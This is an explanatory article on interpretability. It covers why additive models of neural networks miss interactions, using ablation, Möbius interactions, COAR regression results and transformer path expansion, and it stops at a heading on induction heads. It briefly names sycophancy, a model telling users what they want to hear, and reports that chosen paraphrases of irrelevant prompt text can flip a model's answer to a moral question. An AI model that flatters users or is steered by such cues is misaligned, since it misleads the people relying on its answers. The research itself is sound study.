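# Serial composition and interaction effects that additive models of neural networks miss

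## Additive accounts of a network and what counts as an interaction

An additive account describes a neural network's output as a constant plus a fixed contribution from each part. A part is any piece that a researcher can remove or replace on its own, such as a layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a word of the input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, report many of their results as a list of parts with a score for each. The list is accurate as long as each part has the same effect whatever the other parts are doing. If one part's effect depends on another, the two interact, and no set of individual scores can reproduce the output for every combination of parts present or absent.

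### Why a transformer looks like a sum

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers revises the vectors, and a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the last vector into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. When only two answers are possible, the difference between their logits is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the first answer. For a yes-or-no output, "logit" means this difference.

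The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions: each head gives the available positions weights that sum to one, and its output is a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately, through a wide row of units with a nonlinear activation function. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers connect. Every layer takes its input from a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. Write $x_0$ for the embedding and $o_1, \dots, o_L$ for the outputs of the layers. The final vector is

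$$x_L = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_L$$

and, leaving aside a normalisation step discussed below, the logit of an answer with unembedding vector $w$ is $w \cdot x_0 + w \cdot o_1 + \dots + w \cdot o_L$. Each term is one layer's direct contribution to the answer. An attention layer splits further. Its usual formula stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum over heads, which is why Elhage and colleagues call the heads "independent and additive".

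Reading off these terms is a standard technique called direct logit attribution, and it can give a sensible picture of a real model. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) applied it to Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of many things associated with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, even when they don't answer the prompt. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries at once. A mixed group does both, and the feed-forward layers also raise the scores of countries in general. Most of these mechanisms would do badly alone, but Italy gets the highest score because their contributions overlap on it.

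The sum is not exact in most transformers because they apply layer normalisation before the unembedding. This divides the residual stream by its own standard deviation, which depends on every component at once. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small. They compared each head's direct logit attribution, which holds the divisor constant, with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

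Some recent models also drop the plain sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studies hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams and learned matrices that mix them, and points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four such streams, mixed in a way that depends on the token. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a weighted sum of earlier layer outputs, with weights from a softmax over depth computed separately for each token. Because softmax weights add up to one, a larger weight on one layer leaves less for the others, so the layers' contributions depend on each other before any further computation.

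But the main problem with the additive reading would remain in a model with one stream and no normalisation. The output $o_5$ is a function of the residual stream that layer 5 receives, which already contains $o_1$ to $o_4$, so removing a head in layer 1 changes the later terms too. Elhage and colleagues show that this dependence starts with two layers. In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, the logits are a linear function of the tokens once the attention weights are fixed at their recorded values. With two layers, heads in the second can use what heads in the first wrote. This allows mechanisms that no one-layer model has, such as induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. The sum over layers can always be written down for one run on one input, but an additive account also requires that each term would stay the same if the other terms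 were removed.

### Parallel circuits and the ideal gas

Statistics supplies a separate reason to expect sums. Suppose the answer $y$ is yes or no, and $a$ and $b$ are two pieces of evidence that are independent of each other once the answer is given. Bayes' rule then yields

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{no}\mid a,b)} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} + \log\frac{P(a\mid \text{yes})}{P(a\mid \text{no})} + \log\frac{P(b\mid \text{yes})}{P(b\mid \text{no})}$$

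which is a constant plus one contribution per source. If yes and no start out equally likely and each source alone favours yes at 2:1, the two together favour it at 4:1. Odds multiply, so log-odds add.

Dmitry Vaintrob made this into a model of neural networks in 2025. The right answer to a classification task depends on many features of the input, and a network of limited size learns only some of them. Those features leave the answer uncertain even if the task is deterministic, so the best possible output is the log-odds of the answer given the learned features. If the features carry independent evidence, that output is a sum with one term per feature. A network can compute it with circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out one computation) that run in parallel, share nothing, and combine only when their logits are added. Vaintrob compares each circuit to a well-calibrated forecaster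 with private information, and the whole model to the ideal gas in physics, which is useful even though it leaves out the forces between molecules.

One of his examples is simple image networks, which seem to treat an animal's nose and ear as separate lines of evidence about which animal it is. He and Nina Panickssery saw similar decompositions in networks that classify handwritten digits. The example he trusts most is modular addition, where a small network learns to compute the remainder when $x+y$ is divided by $p$.

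Modular addition is also where the model can face a detailed check. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ends up with weights that follow a cosine wave of a single frequency, and the logits are a sum over neurons, which the paper describes as majority voting. For the group of neurons with frequency $\omega$, once the terms that depend on the neurons' individual phases cancel, the contribution to the logit of candidate answer $j$ is proportional to

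$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\big)\cos\big(\omega(x+y-j)\big) = \tfrac12\cos\big(\omega(x+y-j)\big) + \tfrac14\cos\big(\omega(2x-j)\big) + \tfrac14\cos\big(\omega(2y-j)\big).$$

The first term peaks at the right answer for every frequency, and the frequencies mostly cancel elsewhere, as Vaintrob's picture predicts. But the other two terms peak at $2x$ and $2y$, also for every frequency, so the frequencies share an error that independent forecasters would not share. The network still gives the right answer because the correct peak is twice as high. Its logits are exactly additive over neurons, but treating the terms as independent evidence is only an approximation.

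The same network shows how much depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are the two inputs $x$ and $y$, the output is far from a sum, and all of the interaction between them takes place inside the neurons. When He and colleagues replaced the trained network's activation function with a linear one, which makes the logits a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$, accuracy fell from 100% to about 4%, or one in 23.

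*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an experiment that keeps only the strongest input frequencies of a trained modular-addition network. Under ordinary training, an average of 6.7 frequencies is enough to recover 95% of the full test accuracy. This is consistent with a handful of parallel circuits, but accuracy is a poor test of whether their logits add, for reasons of scale discussed below.

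Vaintrob says that the model is not a theorem or even a loose law, and that it breaks as soon as either the network or the notion of a feature becomes at all complicated, at which point one needs a proper causal analysis. He makes the weaker claim, citing only indirect evidence, that every nontrivial network has some layers that are roughly sums of quantities computed earlier. In a follow-up post, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, he treats a network as a bucket of circuits, each with a complexity and an effect on the error. He notes that this leaves out, among other things, the dependence of sequential circuits on one another, which is extensive in a language model with dozens of layers.

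### Removing parts, and the interaction of a pair

Testing whether a part's contribution is fixed requires varying the other parts. The usual method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see how the network's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the main versions. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which they consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, such as "The Louvre is in" when the network is processing "The Colosseum is in". This removes only the information that differs between the two prompts and keeps what they share, such as being in English and being about a building.

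Let $f$ be the output of interest and let A and B be two components, with everything else intact. Four runs give four numbers, and the interaction of A and B is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

It is zero exactly when the effect of A is the same with B as without it. Suppose first that the output needs both parts, as in a logical AND:

| | B present | B removed |
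|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 1 | 0 |
| **A removed** | 0 | 0 |

Removing A costs 1, removing B costs 1, and removing both still costs only 1, because there was only 1 to lose. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Now suppose that B is a backup for A, so that either is enough:

| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 1 | 1 |
| **A removed** | 1 | 0 |

Here removing either part alone has no effect, but removing both causes a drop of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive interaction between two parts is called synergy (each needs the other), and a negative one is called redundancy (each can stand in for the other).

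Heimersheim and Nanda note that both patterns occur in transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the AND, and backup heads, which researchers have found in GPT-2, behave like the second table. An additive account built from single ablations overstates the combined effect of the AND pair, giving 2 when the actual total is 1, and understates that of the backup pair, giving 0.

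Many papers instead compute the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses, which has the opposite sign (−1 for the AND and +1 for the backup), but they often do not switch the labels to match. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses this formula and calls positive values synergy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a transformer that classifies particle jets, calls negative values redundancy. Its most extreme pair of heads has single losses that sum to 2.24 and a joint loss of 0.73, which gives −1.51, or +1.51 in the convention used here, a synergy. The paper calls this redundancy because the two heads are highly similar and the damage from removing them overlaps. But if either head could stand in for the other, removing one alone should have caused little loss, and the average single loss was 1.12, more than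 the loss from removing both.

### Three or more parts

With more than two parts the definition extends by inclusion and exclusion. Let $f(S)$ be the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. The Möbius interaction of $S$ is

$$F(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

so that for three parts it is

$$f(ABC) - f(AB) - f(AC) - f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) - f(\emptyset).$$

The interaction $F(T)$ of a group of parts $T$ measures what the group does jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. The number of parts in the group is the order of the interaction. $f(S)$ is the sum of $F(T)$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$, so the full set of interactions reproduces the output under every possible ablation. This full set has $2^n$ terms for $n$ parts. An additive account keeps only the constant $F(\emptyset)$ and the terms of order one, and sets the rest to zero.

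Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, illustrate the transform with a sentiment classifier and the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", treating each word as a part. "Never" and "fails" each have a negative term, but the pair has a large positive one. All the terms sum to +0.98, a clearly positive review. Masking "never" removes every term that contains it, and the sum falls to −0.96. No single score for "never" can therefore match both its negative effect alone and its positive effect in this sentence.

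The pair term $F(AB)$ generally differs from the pairwise interaction of the previous section. $F(AB)$ compares runs in which all other parts are absent, while the two tables compared runs in which all other parts were intact. The interaction from the tables equals the sum of $F$ over every group that contains both A and B. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, consider, for example, a parity network, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. They remove an input by replacing it with a coin flip. Suppose all three inputs are 1. If any are missing, the average output is 0.5, so every term of order one and two is zero and the three-way term accounts for the remaining 0.5. Ablating two inputs while the third stays in place gives a pairwise interaction of 0.5, but does not show that the third input is involved.

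The numbers also depend on the kind of ablation. If we replace missing inputs with zeros in the same example, the single terms become +1 each, the pair terms −2 each and the triple term +4, which also sum to the correct output of 1. An interaction depends on both the network and the rule for what "absent" means, so two studies with different rules can report different interactions for the same network without either being wrong.

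At order three, the sign of the interaction term no longer distinguishes parts that are all necessary from interchangeable backups. For three necessary parts, the only nonzero term is the triple one, at +1. For three interchangeable backups, the terms are +1 for each part, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple, so it takes seven terms to express that any one of the three is enough. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses a variant that avoids these problems by splitting the output into an AND part and an OR part. It applies the Möbius transform to the AND part as usual and to the OR part with the roles of present and absent reversed, so a set of backups can appear as a single OR term.

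### The scale of the output

Everything so far took $f$ for granted, and the choice matters a good deal. Take the two independent sources from before, each worth 2:1 odds, and compute their interaction on three scales:

| Scale | Neither | One source | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.03 |

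The two sources do not affect each other, yet they look synergistic in odds and slightly redundant in probability. Stronger evidence makes the apparent interaction larger. In Vaintrob's own example, each circuit gives 100:1 odds. Two circuits together are right with probability 0.9999, one alone with 0.990, and none with 0.5, so the interaction in probability is −0.48. A perfect pair of backups between the same endpoints would score −0.50. Someone who ablates these circuits and looks only at accuracy will conclude that each backs up the other.

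The error can also go the other way. If the answer starts at log-odds of −4 and two independent circuits each add 2, its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with one circuit and to 0.50 with both. This gives an interaction of +0.28, which looks like synergy. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about single components, noting that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

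Yes-or-no scores are the extreme case. Chughtai and colleagues give the toy example of a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The logit is +0.5 when both conditions hold, −0.5 when one does and −1.5 when neither does, so the interaction is zero. The yes-or-no answer is an AND of the two conditions, with an interaction of +1 that comes entirely from the threshold.

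Something similar may be happening in a vision-language model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies images that conflict with what a model has learned about the world, and identifies 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B that promote the learned answer over the visible one. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 heads flips the model's answer, no single head's removal is enough to flip it. Removing single heads still lowers the logit margin of the learned answer by between 0.2 and 1.7. Heads whose effects simply added up would produce the same pattern of flips, so the pattern alone does not show massive redundancy.

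The scale used to measure effects also changes conclusions about single components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two scales on the same experiment, which replaces feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls a fact. The ratio measuring how strongly the effect concentrates on the subject's last token is 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference.

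Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one, because a component that writes a fixed vector to the residual stream changes this difference by a fixed amount, up to layer normalisation. Its effect on the probability, however, depends on what the other components have written. They also warn that the logit difference can improve merely because an intervention has lowered the wrong answer's logit, so the separate logits need checking too. The case for log-odds is even stronger for interactions, because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale, giving an interaction of zero. An interaction found in accuracy or probability is therefore worth recomputing in log-odds before looking for a mechanism.

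## Testing whether an additive account predicts ablations

An additive account predicts that, after any ablation, the output will equal the constant plus the scores of the remaining parts. A network with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible ablations, too many to check, but a random sample is enough to estimate the account's typical error. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) take this approach in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates thousands of random subsets of components, fits one score per component to the results, and checks the scores against subsets not used in the fit.

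### The procedure

The result depends on the choice of components, output measure and ablation. For most of their image classifiers, Shah and colleagues use convolution filters as components. Each filter is a small grid of weights that responds to one local pattern. Their output measure is the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The margin is on the logit scale, where independent contributions add, but it isn't perfectly additive even when every logit is, because the strongest wrong class can change from one ablation to the next. They ablate a component by setting its weights to zero. They point out that this pushes the network's activations out of their usual range rather than really removing the component, and the scores predict the effect of that push.

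The remaining steps apply to one input at a time:

1. Choose a fraction $\alpha$, such as 5%. Draw a random subset containing that fraction of the components, ablate it, and record the margin. Repeat this $m$ times, at a cost of one run of the network each.
2. For each run, let $x_i$ be 1 if component $i$ stayed in place and 0 otherwise. Find the constant $b$ and scores $w_i$ that minimise the squared error of the prediction $b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$.
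3. Draw new subsets of the same size and compare the predicted margins with the measured ones.
4. Repeat the comparison on larger subsets without refitting.

The last step is the most demanding. If the output is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each part, scores fitted with 5% of the parts ablated will also be right with 10% or 50% ablated. Otherwise, the regression has only found the best linear approximation for networks missing about 5% of their parts.

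### COAR's results

Shah and colleagues ran the test on two ResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers, and a vision transformer (ViT), whose components are single rows of its weight matrices. The table below shows the correlations between predicted and measured margins, averaged over test images. The last column uses simpler leave-one-out scores, which come from ablating each component alone.

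| Network and image dataset | Components | Samples per image | Fraction ablated in fitting | Correlation at that fraction | Correlation on larger subsets | Leave-one-out, at the fitting fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.57 at 7.5%, 0.48 at 10% | 0.34 |
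| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.69 at 7.5%, 0.58 at 10% | 0.65 |

These correlations are high for such a crude model of a deep network, and Shah and colleagues say there was no obvious reason to expect them. But they fall short of showing that the networks are additive. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance that the predictions can account for, so 0.74 corresponds to about 55% and 0.65 to about 42%.

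Some of the rest is estimation error in the scores rather than interaction. The ResNet-50 regression has fewer than five samples per coefficient, and the ViT regression has fewer than three. When Shah and colleagues cut the sample size for ResNet-18 by a factor of five, the correlation fell from about 0.70 to 0.65. In another of their tests, a fully connected network with one layer reached a correlation of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, against 0.65 for a ViT trained on the same images. The logits of a network with a single hidden layer should be exactly additive over neurons, as in the modular-addition network above, so the gap between 0.85 and 1 probably comes from estimation error and from the switch between wrong classes.

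The leave-one-out column is better evidence of interactions. Each leave-one-out score is measured directly, with no sampling error, so in an additive network these scores would predict every ablation perfectly. In ResNet-50 they reach only 0.34. The effect of removing a filter from the intact network must therefore differ substantially from its average effect when 5% of the other filters are also missing.

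The decline on larger subsets also suggests that the effects of ablations are not purely additive. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for ResNet-50 twice, once with 5% of its components ablated and once with 10%. The first set of scores did better on small ablations and the second on large ones. If the effects were additive, two accurate fits would have agreed.

The method also works on language models. For GPT-2, with 64,512 weight vectors as components and the margin averaged over all tokens of a short story, the correlation was 0.89 when 1% of components were missing, 0.85 at 2.5% (the fitting fraction) and 0.83 at 5%. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58. The Phi-2 regression had only 100,000 samples for 55,552 coefficients, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the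 small number of samples.

The same network looks more additive under a smaller intervention. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the chosen filters in ResNet-18 instead of zeroing the weights, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%. We would expect this of any smooth function, because small enough changes to its inputs have nearly linear effects. A high correlation under mild perturbations is therefore weaker evidence of additivity than the same correlation under full ablation.

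Scores of this quality can identify filters that matter for one class. Shah and colleagues ablated eight filters chosen with COAR, which cut ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. But this doesn't test additivity, which would require comparing the drop in margin with the sum of the eight scores.

### Additive effects of prompt cues

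The parts in such a test can also be pieces of the input. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave language models some irrelevant text followed by a question with two possible answers, and varied the text. In one setting, the prompt lists ten animals and then asks whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. In others, the text is a block of technical metadata, or a short story whose sentences come in several paraphrases or with different typos. The additive model predicts the log-odds of one answer against the other, with one coefficient for each choice of text in each slot.

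They fitted this model to 12,000 random prompts for each of 16 language models in 12 settings. On held-out prompts, it explained a median of about 75% of the variance in log-odds, with a range of 54% to 93% in the middle 90% of cases. The coefficients depended little on context. In a separate experiment, they reworded the text around the animal list in fifteen ways. Each rewording shifted the log-odds of all lists by a constant, but the fitted slopes hardly changed (0.44 to 0.46 for a Qwen model and 0.44 to 0.48 for a Llama model).

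The additive model also extrapolated. When Boix-Adsera and Tessler sampled prompts with a bias towards cues that favour one answer, the measured log-odds often followed the predictions far beyond the range of the random prompts. Combining cues that favour the same answer could shift the log-odds by about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts, without any single sentence needing a large effect. In one example, choosing paraphrases for six sentences about a morning walk changed Qwen3-8B's answer to a moral question from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with 99.93%.

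A typical fit still leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. A smaller experiment measured how much of the variance comes from interactions, without using regression. Each of ten slots had two possible animals, and all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ lists were measured, which determines the contribution of effects of every order exactly. This was repeated with 16 different sets of animals. For Qwen2.5-7B, single-slot effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, and adding interactions between pairs of slots raised this to 96.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, single-slot and pair effects together accounted for 95.2%. Lists of paraphrased sentences gave a similar pattern.

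This fits Vaintrob's picture of independent evidence whose log-odds add. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose cues unrelated to the question and to each other, so there was little reason to expect interactions. There is more reason to expect them among the words of "never fails to impress". The additive fit also became worse on lists that repeated an animal, which the prompts used for fitting never did. And additivity over cues doesn't show that the model's components combine additively. Boix-Adsera and Tessler offer no mechanism for it, and a network could produce a sum over cues through components that interact heavily.

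### How a good fit can hide interactions

The share of variance that a linear fit explains depends on the network and on how often the sampling removes each part. Suppose there are two parts, and each stays in place independently with probability $p$. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 when the corresponding part is present and 0 when it is missing. A network that needs both parts computes $xy$, which can be rewritten as

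$$xy = p^2 + p(x-p) + p(y-p) + (x-p)(y-p).$$

The four terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The two linear terms have a variance of $p^3(1-p)$ each, and the last term has $p^2(1-p)^2$. No linear fit can capture any of the last term, so the best one explains a share of

$$\frac{2p^3(1-p)}{2p^3(1-p)+p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This is 2/3 when $p = 0.5$ and about 97% when $p = 0.95$, even though the function is purely an interaction. The same steps give $(1-2p)^2/(1-2p+2p^2)$ for an exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one part is present, and $2(1-p)/(2-p)$ for an OR, in which each part backs up the other.

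| Pair | Explained at $p=0.5$ | Explained at $p=0.9$ | Explained at $p=0.95$ | Output predicted with both missing, fitted at $p=0.95$ | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 67% | 95% | 97% | −0.90 | 0 |
| XOR | 0% | 78% | 90% | 1.81 | 0 |
| OR | 67% | 18% | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |

At 5% ablation, a given pair of parts is missing together in only 0.25% of samples. Nearly all the data come from the intact network or from networks that lack one of the two parts, and a linear model can fit those data closely. Its prediction for the double ablation is badly wrong, but this hardly affects the average error. In the ResNet-50 experiment, a given pair of filters is missing together in about 250 of the 100,000 samples, and there are 258 million pairs.

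In a real network, backups are the easiest of the three to miss, even though the linear fit to a lone OR pair gets worse as $p$ rises. At $p = 0.95$ the output of a backup pair almost never changes, so its variance is 0.0025, compared with 0.088 for an AND pair, and this is small next to the variance from other parts. In a network whose output is the sum of 100 solo parts and 100 backup pairs, each worth 1, the backups supply half of the output. At 5% ablation, a linear fit still explains 95% of the variance, but it gives each backup part a score of 0.05. It therefore predicts that removing all 200 backup parts would lower the output by 10, when the actual loss is 100.

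The rewriting of $xy$ works for any number of parts. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that the mean squared error of the best linear fit equals the total squared weight of all terms of order two and higher. They were studying linear models of how a network's predictions depend on which examples were in its training data, but the theorem holds for any function of parts that are either present or absent. The weights depend on $p$, so "87% additive" can't be interpreted without knowing how the parts were sampled. In the exact experiment of Boix-Adsera and Tessler, both options for each slot were equally common, so $p = 0.5$. Their 87.3% is therefore much better evidence of additivity than the same figure at 5% ablation would be.

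Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error without fitting any scores. Draw a random subset, then make a second one by keeping each part's state with probability $\rho$ and redrawing it otherwise. The average product of the two outputs equals

$$B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots$$

where $B_k$ is the total squared weight of order $k$. Measuring this average at a few values of $\rho$ and fitting a polynomial gives $B_0$ and $B_1$. At $\rho = 1$ the two subsets are identical and the average is the sum of all the weights, so subtracting $B_0$ and $B_1$ leaves the error of the best linear fit. The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision but not on the number of parts, which is attractive when there are tens of thousands of them.

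In their own experiment on 1,000 test images, almost half had an error below 10% of the total, which includes $B_0$, the square of the average output. An image with a large average margin can therefore have a low relative error even if the linear terms explain little of the variation around that average. This may partly explain why they found the best fits on images that the networks classified confidently.

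Saunshi and colleagues' most extreme example of a hidden group effect is a threshold. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever more than 10 of 20 parts are present, and each part stays in place with probability 0.95. Removing one particular part changes the answer only if exactly 10 of the other 19 remain, which happens about once in ten million cases. Removing ten parts makes the answer wrong every time. They note that a smooth version of this threshold becomes a sum again in log-odds, as in the divisibility example above, so fitting the margin, as COAR does, avoids the problem. However, changing the output scale does not remove a threshold in an earlier layer.

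### What to report

Correlation should be reported with $R^2$, the share of variance explained, computed on held-out ablations as one minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of the measured outputs. Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, which are to be expected when a fit is applied to larger subsets. When an additive model of the AND pair is fit at 5% ablation and tested at 50%, the correlation between prediction and outcome is 0.82, but $R^2$ is −0.09, which means the model does worse than always guessing the average.

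If doubling the number of samples raises the held-out $R^2$, part of the shortfall was estimation error. A more flexible surrogate, fitted to the same samples and tested on the same held-out ones, can then show how much of the rest is predictable structure. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) made this comparison for training data and found that a kernel model, which can represent interactions, consistently had less error than a linear one. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) used only a nonlinear surrogate, because methods such as COAR assume additive effects. The surrogate predicts how small changes to the particles in a jet shift a classifier's logit. For standard transformers, its median held-out $R^2$ fell from 1.00 with one block of layers to between 0.85 and 0.88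 with eight. The means were about 0.1 lower than the medians, so some jets fit much worse than the typical one. Without a linear fit for comparison, these figures don't show how much the interactions contribute.

Testing several ablation fractions is more informative than testing one, especially with a separate fit at each. In an additive network the scores do not depend on the fraction. For an AND pair, each part's score equals $p$, the fraction of components kept, so it falls from 0.95 at 5% ablation to 0.5 at 50%. For a backup pair, it equals $1-p$ and rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Scores that fall as more of the network is ablated therefore suggest synergy, and scores that rise suggest redundancy. Very high fractions are less useful because a heavily ablated network may no longer resemble the original. Shah and colleagues found that removing a random 15% of components significantly reduced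 accuracy in their ResNets, though not in their ViT.

The test should jointly ablate both random subsets and groups that might interact, such as heads with similar behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies eleven heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence, some of which are backups for the others. Removing all eleven together lowered the margin by 1.30, while the effects of removing each head alone add up to 0.67. A random set of heads of the same size was approximately additive, so a test that used only random sets would have missed this interaction.

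If there are few enough candidates, one can test every pair. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* tested all 15 pairs of its model's six most important heads. The strongest interactions, including the extreme pair described above, were between heads in the same layer. Most pairs with one head in the first layer and one in the second were close to additive. For larger numbers of parts, algorithms such as ProxySPEX search for the important interactions.

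The scale also matters when groups of heads are ablated. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removed the ten most important heads together. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the individual effects for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others, which the paper attributes to dependencies between heads. But the paper measures effects by KL divergence, a measure of how much the ablation changes the output probabilities, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Two heads that each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction would therefore give a ratio of about 2 without interacting.

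Random comparison sets should match the group in size and in the layers they come from, which is difficult when the group is large. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), one group in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, including most of the heads in 17 layers, so every layer-matched set must overlap it. The control shared 222 heads with the group, and ablating the control alone destroyed 90.5% of the behaviour.

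## Tracing computation that runs through several layers

A sum over layers fails to predict the effects of ablation because of serial composition, in which a later layer uses an earlier layer's output. Elhage and colleagues worked out exactly where this happens in two-layer, attention-only transformers.

### Expanding the logits into paths

Leave out biases and layer normalisation, and suppose that each layer has 12 heads. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$. Head $g$ in the first layer gives position $k$ a weight $A^g_{ik}$, multiplies the vector there by a matrix $W^g$ (the product of the head's output and value matrices, or OV matrix), and adds up the results. After the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is

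$$x_i = e_i + \sum_g \sum_k A^g_{ik} W^g e_k.$$

A head $h$ in the second layer does the same with $x_j$ as its input. Substituting the formula for $x_j$ and multiplying by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives the logits:

$$U e_i \;+\; \sum_{h} \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, U W^h e_j \;+\; \sum_{g,h} \sum_{j,k} A^h_{ij} A^g_{jk}\, U W^h W^g e_k.$$

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the output. The second is a sum of 24 terms, one for each head in either layer. The third is a sum of 12 × 12 = 144 terms, one for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. The total is 169, or 13 × 13, because a path can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer.

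With the attention weights fixed at their values from a normal run, the logits are exactly this sum, but 144 of its terms are paths through pairs of heads. Zeroing the output of head $g$ removes its own path and the 12 paths that continue from it through the second layer. The interaction of $g$ and $h$ is exactly the path through both. For this frozen model, the path expansion is therefore the same as the earlier Möbius expansion, with heads as the parts. Heads in the same layer do not interact, and there are no terms above order two.

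Elhage and colleagues call a pair of this kind a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one head with attention pattern $A^hA^g$ and matrix $W^hW^g$. For example, two heads that each attend one token back act together like one head that attends two tokens back.

### Query, key and value composition

The attention weights are not really fixed, however. A head computes them from a query at the position that is attending and a key at each position it could attend to. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top M^h x_j$, where $M^h$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the softmax turns a row of scores into weights. In the second layer, write $x_i = e_i + r_i$, where $r_i$ is everything the first-layer heads wrote at position $i$. The score then splits into four parts:

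$$e_i^\top M^h e_j + r_i^\top M^h e_j + e_i^\top M^h r_j + r_i^\top M^h r_j.$$

In the second part, first-layer heads have changed the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third they have changed the key (K-composition), and in the last, both. In V-composition, first-layer heads have changed the value, which is the content that head $h$ copies from the positions it attends to.

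Only V-composition adds terms to the path expansion, which are the 144 two-head paths. Q- and K-composition act through the attention pattern $A^h$, which the expansion treats as fixed. The attention scores are a sum, but the softmax is nonlinear, so the logits don't split into separate terms that match those in the scores. Q- and K-composition are also more flexible than V-composition, which only moves information twice, because they let one head change where another attends depending on the text.

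### An induction head, step by step

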